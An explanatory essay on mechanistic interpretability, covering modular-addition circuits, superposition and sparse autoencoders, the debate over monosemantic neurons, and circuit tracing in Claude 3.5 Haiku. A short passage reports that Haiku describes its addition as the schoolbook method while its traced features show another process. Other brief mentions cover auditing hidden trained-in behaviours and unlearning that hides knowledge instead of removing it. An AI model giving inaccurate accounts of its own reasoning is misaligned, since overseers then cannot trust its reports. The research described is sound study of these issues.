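A clock face shows why averaging works. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. If you mark the midpoint between the two numbers in each pair, all three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on a different line. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint falls on, or which thin slice around that line it falls in. Zhong's team calls this procedure the Pizza.

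It has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. The formula for the score shows the problem:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about some pairs, depending on the difference between the numbers, and the team found that it was. When they isolated each of three circles in one such network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one may be close together on another. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle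 and 91% with three.

The two kinds of network had nearly the same design and both got every answer right, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Which method a network learned depended on how much it could vary its attention. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can compute. As the team gradually limited the attention, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner.

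Even for this small task, the well-understood networks are a minority. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles clearly enough to meet the team's criterion, and in deeper networks the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others laid the numbers out along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left those for later work.

The crab circuits that Prinz and her colleagues simulated had very different settings but shared one mechanism. Whether the adding networks also share a mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each unit is active for a limited set of possible answers, and the network combines many such sets to single out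 one answer.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. The units in the networks give less exact information than remainders do, so they call their version approximate. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

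This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the difference between the Clock and the Pizza still matters, because predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which one it uses. An earlier attempt to unify such results also gives reason for caution. One team claimed that a single algorithm explained how networks learn both modular addition and the combination of permutations (reorderings of a list). Another team then studied permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

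### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers would have fewer arguments of this kind if they could measure how good an explanation is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to do this by using explanations to prove how accurate a network is. Their network's task, returning the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, is even simpler than modular addition.

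They trained 151 small transformers, which were right 99.92% of the time on average, and found the same mechanism in all of them. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it would, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

A computer can prove how accurate such a network is, without any explanation of how it works, by trying all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and the person who runs it learns nothing about the mechanism. Someone who understands the mechanism can do it with fewer operations. For example, if the order of the numbers doesn't matter, they don't need to check every order separately.

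Gross and colleagues used part of their explanation to shorten the proof to about 34 million operations, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2 million operations, but the best of these guaranteed only 70%. The networks' accuracy hadn't changed, so the lower guarantee shows how much the explanation had left out.

The trouble comes from small irregularities in the weights that don't seem to follow any pattern. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an error of up to 0.1. In practice the errors mostly cancel out, but if nobody knows how they combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. In some of the shortest proofs these allowances grew so large that the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero. Gross and colleagues, whose networks had only one layer and one attention head, see this as a major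 obstacle.

### What the adding network had that a language model lacks

Jonas and Kording could record and change every part of the chip, and Nanda's team could do the same with their network, so complete access can't explain the difference. The network was easier to understand because it was trained only on modular addition, which left a single procedure to find. A language model translates, writes code and answers history questions with the same weights, and processing a sentence may be more like starting Donkey Kong than like adding two numbers. Nanda's team warn that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work even for this network.

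They also had the right mathematics. Once they saw the regular waves in the network's activity, they could use centuries-old trigonometry. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on networks that multiply modulo 113, shows how much the choice of mathematics matters. Earlier researchers had looked for the same waves in such networks and found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. The paper argues that they had used a tool suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so the network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which equals 17 modulo 113. If you arrange the numbers by exponent instead of size, the pattern becomes simple again and shows that the network is adding on a circle.

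The earlier researchers had every weight, and they missed the procedure only because they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Nobody knows the right order for most of what a language model does, such as summarising a document, for which there is no trigonometric identity. Arithmetic is a partial exception, and researchers have partly traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

Finally, Nanda's team could check their explanation against every possible input, and each sum had one correct answer. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long, so researchers have to test a sample and hope that the mechanism they found also operates in the rest. For many of those inputs, people wouldn't agree on the right output.

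The parts of the adding network were also unusually easy to label. Most of its units dealt with a single frequency, so once the team knew the frequencies, they could say what those units were for. In networks trained on photographs and text, researchers found many units that did not fit a single label.

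## The neuron that responds to cats and cars: what one artificial neuron means

InceptionV1 is a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. Unit 55 in its layer 4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to both cats and cars. For years, interpretability researchers used it as the standard example of a neuron with no single meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it does have a single meaning. He was rejecting a view that had since shaped much of the field's work.

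### Cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs

Cammarata, Chris Olah and four colleagues described the neuron 4e:55 in 2020. They studied the network InceptionV1 as a biologist studies tissue, one neuron and one connection at a time, and found much of it surprisingly understandable. They could see how the network builds a circle detector from curves, and a car detector from wheels and windows.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers collect the photographs that activate it most. They can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds strongly. For unit 4e:55, the results showed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This makes it a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several things that appear unrelated.

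Such neurons make the connections hard to interpret. Suppose 4e:55 has a large positive weight to a unit in the next layer. If 4e:55 responded only to cats, we could infer from the weight that the next unit uses evidence of cats. But because 4e:55 also responds to cars, the next unit could just as well be using evidence of cars, and each additional layer adds more possibilities. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these neurons "a significant barrier" to the original project.

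In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a unit that responded to cars and connected to a set of units in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. The network seemed to be storing "car" across the dog units in a pattern that later layers could pick out again. They called this superposition, and thought it explained why one neuron might respond to both cats and cars. Cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex also respond to several things, but Rigotti and his colleagues had argued that this mixing helps the animal with its task. Under superposition, a network mixes things only because it has too few neurons to give each thing its own.

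### Five features in two neurons

Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic developed the idea in 2022 with very small networks. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it using two neurons that represent five concepts, including a dog, an apple and a heart. If the other two are a car and a shoe, each concept could have its own direction in the plane, spaced evenly like the points of a five-pointed star. A dog would then set neuron A to 1 and neuron B to 0, and an apple would set them to 0.309 and 0.951.

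A later unit tests for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. The table shows the sums that five such units would compute.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total if only a dog is present | Total if a dog and a heart are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.191 |
| Apple | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 | 0.618 |
| Heart | −0.809 | 0.588 | −0.809 | 0.191 |
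| Car | −0.809 | −0.588 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| Shoe | 0.309 | −0.951 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

If each unit also has a bias of −0.31 and replaces negative totals with zero, a dog alone activates only the dog unit. So two neurons can represent any one of five things without error. But if a dog and a heart appear together, only the apple unit responds, because the apple lies between them on the circle. Neighbouring pairs, such as a dog and an apple, still activate the correct units, but the other five of the ten possible pairs do not.

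How much this confusion matters depends on how often the concepts occur. If each of the five concepts is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.1% of inputs. A network that gave each neuron to one concept would avoid the confusion, but it would have room for only two concepts and would miss at least one of the other three in about 3% of inputs. Overlap therefore causes fewer errors when concepts are rare. If each concept were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 81% of inputs, and overlap would cause frequent errors. Most things a language model has to represent are rare. Few sentences mention a given bridge or a given football club, and hardly any mention both. A real layer also has thousands of units instead of two, so it can hold many more directions than it has units, with only slight overlap between the directions.

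A researcher who records only neuron A would see it respond strongly to dogs and weakly to apples and shoes, so it would look polysemantic. The researcher would also learn nothing from this combination, since any other order of the five concepts around the circle would have worked equally well. If real networks are like this, studying them one neuron at a time is the wrong approach.

### Sparse autoencoders

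The proposed remedy was to look for the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has a long list of features, often many times longer than the number of units it is trying to explain. For each set of activations x, it gives every feature a strength f of zero or more, then adds up the features' directions in those amounts to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training tries to reduce

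loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. With no penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once to describe a single word. If the penalty is too large, the autoencoder leaves out information.

In the example above, an apple produces the activations 0.309 and 0.951. The autoencoder could describe them as 0.309 of neuron A plus 0.951 of neuron B, with strengths that add up to 1.26, or as a single feature that points in the apple's direction, with strength 1. Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The penalty can also favour a false description. A dog and a heart together produce activations of 0.191 and 0.588, which are exactly 0.618 times the apple's, and describing them as a faint apple gives a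 lower penalty than describing them as a dog and a heart.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model with one layer and 512 feed-forward units, and extracted more than 4,000 features. On a readability scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it was for, while the median feature scored 12. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that sparse autoencoders also split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

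In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in other languages and in photographs. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. They also found features for faulty code, flattery and deception, but warned that a model can represent lying without lying. About two thirds of the 34 million features never became active on the text the researchers used to check them.

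### Problems with the features

The features were easy to read, and at least some had the expected effect when researchers changed them. It was less clear whether a sparse autoencoder had found the parts the network itself uses.

One way to check the reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activations and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually reduced a language model's ability to predict text to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for replacing one layer, and studying how features interact requires replacing several. He suspected that many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

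The list of features also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. In a large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features appeared again in another run. If the features were the network's own parts, the lists from separate runs should have overlapped much more. Each autoencoder may have found a different sample of a much longer list, in which case no single list is complete.

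In another control, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, so the networks hadn't learned anything. The features still looked interpretable, and on the usual overall measures they were often hard to tell from features of trained models. This may be because the text itself contains rare, overlapping patterns, and a random network passes many of them on. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but researchers can't show this by counting how many features are easy to describe.

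Simpler methods often did as well as sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because an ordinary probe had done better at detecting harmful requests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on the premise that neurons are a poor starting point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that the feed-forward neurons of language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. The paper's first version appeared in January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay.

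### The V shape

Cammarata had looked at the pictures for neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might have in common. In his account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he then saw a V shape. A cat's face tapers from its ears to its chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

The new label covers things nobody had included in the old one. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs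 and other objects.

This is better evidence than a new label that fits pictures already seen, because someone who thought of 4e:55 as a cat-and-car neuron wouldn't have expected pool tables. It doesn't show how much of the neuron's response the V explains. The 2020 description also included cat legs, which fit the V less obviously. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the underlying feature they share. If a cat's face activates the neuron more strongly than a plain V of the same size and angle, then "V shape" is only part of the description.

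Cammarata also takes back the evidence from the car unit and the dog units. For superposition to be useful, some later unit has to pick the car out of the pattern again, and he now says no unit does. The car example was the only one he saw, and he knows of no other published example.

In his most interesting experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. In the retrained network, which had the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones had broader meanings. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have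 separate neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have been the most confusing.

This is evidence against superposition in that network, though Cammarata judged the neurons himself. It doesn't show how language models store rare facts, where the argument from rarity is strongest.

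His main explanation for the remaining mixtures is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from its first meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model began by responding to the letters "iy". It then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a researcher who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

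He doesn't claim that every odd mixture has this cause. Poor tools, poor explanations and poor training can all make a neuron look worse than it is, and he keeps superposition as a last possibility. But people are so good at finding themes that someone determined to connect cats with cars will probably find a link, and could do the same for a random pair. The best protection is to write the description down and test whether it predicts the neuron's responses to new material.

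### From 1.7% to 90%

The most widely noticed figures come from language models. In 2023, Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project in which one language model wrote descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in another, GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main function, though many also have minor ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

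A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Many recent models need the distinction because their feed-forward units are more complicated than a single weighted sum. Each unit computes two sums, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies them:

activation = s(g) × u

The function s(g) is close to zero when the gate g is well below zero and close to g when g is well above zero. If g is 3, s(g) is about 2.86, so a value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7 and a value of −2 gives about −5.7. The unit multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts what a positive one would have added. The two signs can therefore have quite different effects, so it's reasonable to describe them separately.

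But this changes what the percentage means. Suppose a unit becomes strongly positive for tax law and strongly negative for birdsong. The neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated subjects, but if we count its positive and negative poles separately, each responds to only one.

The test changed too. In the 2023 project, a language model predicted from the written description how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of text, and the description passed only if the prediction was close. The new audits check whether the things that activate a pole belong together. A neuron could pass the new test and fail the old one, because "words to do with ships" may be true of it without specifying which ships activate it, or how strongly. The models are also six years apart. For these reasons, thezvi, who calls the essay a solid contribution, denies that there was a like-for-like jump from 1.7%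 to 90%.

The GPT-2 XL result is a closer comparison because the model is the same. With 500 neurons, chance would usually shift the 70% by no more than about four percentage points. Deciding what counts as one meaning is a larger source of uncertainty. Cammarata explains in a footnote that the figure for Qwen3-32B depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as one thing. His example is a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He writes that he doesn't think a single score matters much, and put the number back because early readers felt lost without it.

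### The objections

Some reactions were ecstatic, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were mostly less enthusiastic. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in the subject.

Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds on a circle, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata answers that the reason meanings share a neuron matters more than their number. He would treat two or three meanings in one neuron as a group, probably together because they are similar within the network. This position is coherent, but it makes "one main job" a weaker claim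 than most readers of the 90% figure will have assumed.

Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nobody would find that by studying either neuron alone, and even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons.

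Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises two harsher views. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

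Cammarata had already conceded part of Potts's point, since he calls the essay a working hypothesis and labels its most ambitious claim "highly speculative". But the retrained versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than "hunch" suggests, because other people can examine them. Hilton's percentage and Cammarata's could both be right, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose main role he can describe, while Hilton is talking about how much of the model's working anyone understands. Cammarata answers that kind of pessimism by comparing the work to a crossword. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, so the whole network might be easier to understand than a few selected parts. He expects this to happen, but nobody has yet explained enough of a large language model to test it.

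### The technical paper

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the more detailed companion paper that Cammarata had promised. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some groups of feed-forward units, the "experts", process any given token.

First they tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This result is useful because a neuron's weak activations are the hardest to explain. But even this small increase may matter, since Bushnaq criticized sparse autoencoders on the grounds that small increases in error can hide large losses of ability.

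They also studied what each neuron does for the rest of the network by tracing what activates it and which later parts use its output, then grouping its strong activations by role. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the others. Their conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title. They write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that can be described briefly.

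Finally, they tested whether the descriptions could predict when a neuron fires, which is the best answer so far to the worry about finding themes everywhere. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in ordinary language. Another model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, for example, so almost any description of a Colorado neuron would do well. Using passages about Utah as the alternative would be a stricter test.

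In a more demanding simulation, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Other researchers soon tested the first result on more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need if their error may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. That fits the claim that bigger models are cleaner, but 21.5% is still well above the 7.8% that Tigges's team found for their one model. And because the largest Gemma 3 has so many more neurons, it needs about twenty times as many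 per token as the smallest.

### What a readable neuron would explain

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron in a language model has a short, accurate description, researchers could start studying a model without a sparse autoencoder. They would then avoid the doubts about whether the autoencoder's features belong to the network. They would also know more about the model's neurons than anyone knows about the brain cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston, which doctors can test on only a few hundred pictures.

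Researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to explain how the model reaches an answer. Knowing what each transistor does isn't enough to explain the 6502 microprocessor, and even to explain a network trained to add, Nanda's team needed trigonometry as well as labels for the units.

Some of the missing information lies in how a neuron affects the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, described a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most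 about 1% of the cases they sampled.

They also tried to make models get facts wrong, and usually had to change many neurons to do so. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so they could be interpreted even though the fact wasn't stored in one place. The same is probably true of behaviour that people worry about. Cammarata expects "deception" to be a rough first label for many smaller parts, so there may be no single deception neuron to switch off.

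Knowing the neurons can already help explain some behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training.

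Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "forget" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Such models give fewer correct answers on a test, as they would if the knowledge were gone. Comparing each neuron before and after the training helped to show that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The test scores alone could not have revealed this, and the researchers also needed a specific question to guide the comparison.

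Explaining a single answer takes more than describing individual neurons. In the model that Tigges's team studied, the 320 strongest expert neurons in each layer were enough to keep the predictions for a token nearly unchanged. Even with a good description of each of these neurons, a researcher would still have to work out, layer by layer, which ones affected which others and which of those effects changed the answer.

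## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and plans rhymes

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the fullest attempt yet to work out which parts of a commercial language model influence which others as it produces an answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to sums, rhymes, medical questions and other tasks. The researchers compare their diagrams to a wiring diagram of the brain, but each one covers only a single prompt, the text given to the model.

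### A more readable copy

The team trained a second network to stand in for Haiku's feed-forward layers, because they thought that most of Haiku's own neurons mixed unrelated things. This network, called a transcoder, predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, which only redescribes the activations at one place in a model.

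In the team's version, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can add to the output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

output₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the weights that determine what those features add at layer 3. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

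The transcoder copies the feed-forward layers only roughly, and its predictions had a normalised error of 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for a smaller model with 18 layers. When the transcoder replaced all the smaller model's feed-forward layers at once, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the copy's values and Haiku's at every point. They also reuse Haiku's attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from earlier ones. These corrections make the copy's output exactly the same as Haiku's, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

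With the attention pattern fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.3, the first feature adds 0.6 to the second feature's total. The second feature becomes active if its total passes a threshold. The researchers draw the features as points and the effects as arrows in an attribution graph. The errors are also points in the graph, but no arrows lead to them because nobody knows what caused them.

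Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows that matter least to the answer. This usually cuts the number of points to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The graph may still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

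Finally, the researchers test the graph on Haiku itself. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. If the Texas step matters, changing the state should change the capital. The researchers suppress the Texas features and activate California features, which they found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answers "Sacramento".

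### Two routes to 95

The team could describe features for addition much more precisely than usual. They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they knew exactly which sums activated it. They had mislabelled some of the same features when they looked only at ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

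When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses several paths in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path finds only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that activates "the sum ends in 5". A third path, of medium precision, also contributes. Together, the paths favour 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to pick out 95 as the one closest to 92.

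The team tested whether the two paths were separate by suppressing groups of features, driving them to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a number that ends in 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of the size mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number that ends in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for the inputs' approximate values did not affect the path for the last digit.

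The model needs something like the "6 plus 9" feature because a single unit can't recognise a sum in one step. Imagine a unit that should respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its total is one amount that depends on the first number, p, plus another that depends on the second, q. For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together, the totals come to

p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3)

which is also what 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 come to. If the unit responds to both of the first pair, it must also respond to at least one of the second pair, which add up to 4 and 6. The "6 plus 9" feature gets round this by responding to one particular combination, like the mixed cell in the monkey's task.

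Haiku also uses this feature outside arithmetic exercises. It becomes active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The model can get that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and the 6 and the 9 again give a final digit of 5. When the team replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead. This is much better evidence for the feature's role than a list of texts that activate it, because the researchers knew what the change should do in an unfamiliar setting.

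Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before, including those for the rough estimate, which Haiku had not mentioned. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. If so, its answer describes how people say they add. Like people, though, Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits.

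### Choosing the rhyme first

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because it produces one token at a time, it could have begun the second line without planning its ending and chosen a rhyming word only at the end. The researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

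The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break, which is a token of its own. There, before the second line had begun, features for the sound of "grab it" were activating features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. When they tried the intervention at different tokens, it changed the ending only at the line break.

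The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" earlier in the line, through features for comparisons. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku used a transition that suited "habit".

To test whether this worked on other poems, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected, a poem about moonlight continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" injected, a poem about rain ended in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

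The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that the researchers inserted. When they didn't intervene, they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned the word in advance.

### The search for plans in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published its weights. They have looked for planning in open models instead, with mixed results.

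*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of planning. In forward planning, the model represents a word ahead of time, which causes it to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. If a model represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and therefore writes "Austin" two words later, it has planned forward. This isn't backward planning, because the model would have written the "is" in between anyway.

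They tested the Qwen-3 family of models, first with a simple task. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose features they studied, chose "an" reliably. Its features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five helped models that had wrongly chosen "a". The same changes hardly affected sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and seems to be the default.

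For couplets, the researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted features for a different one. The two larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without interference. This is forward planning, though not very reliable. To check for backward planning, the researchers took the lines the models had written with and without the new rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the models finish them again while still pushing towards the new rhyme. The models produced it about equally often after both kinds of line. They therefore hadn't worded the altered lines to prepare for the new rhyme, whereas Haiku seems to have used "like" to prepare for its ending. The largest model did sometimes plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

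*What's the plan?* (2026) tests more families of models. All of them changed their rhymes after an intervention on the last word of the first line, but only some did after an intervention on the line break. The paper suggests that some information passes from the rhyming word to later positions without going through the line break. It also finds that, in all 23 models it tests, the answer a model is about to give affects its choice of "a" or "an".

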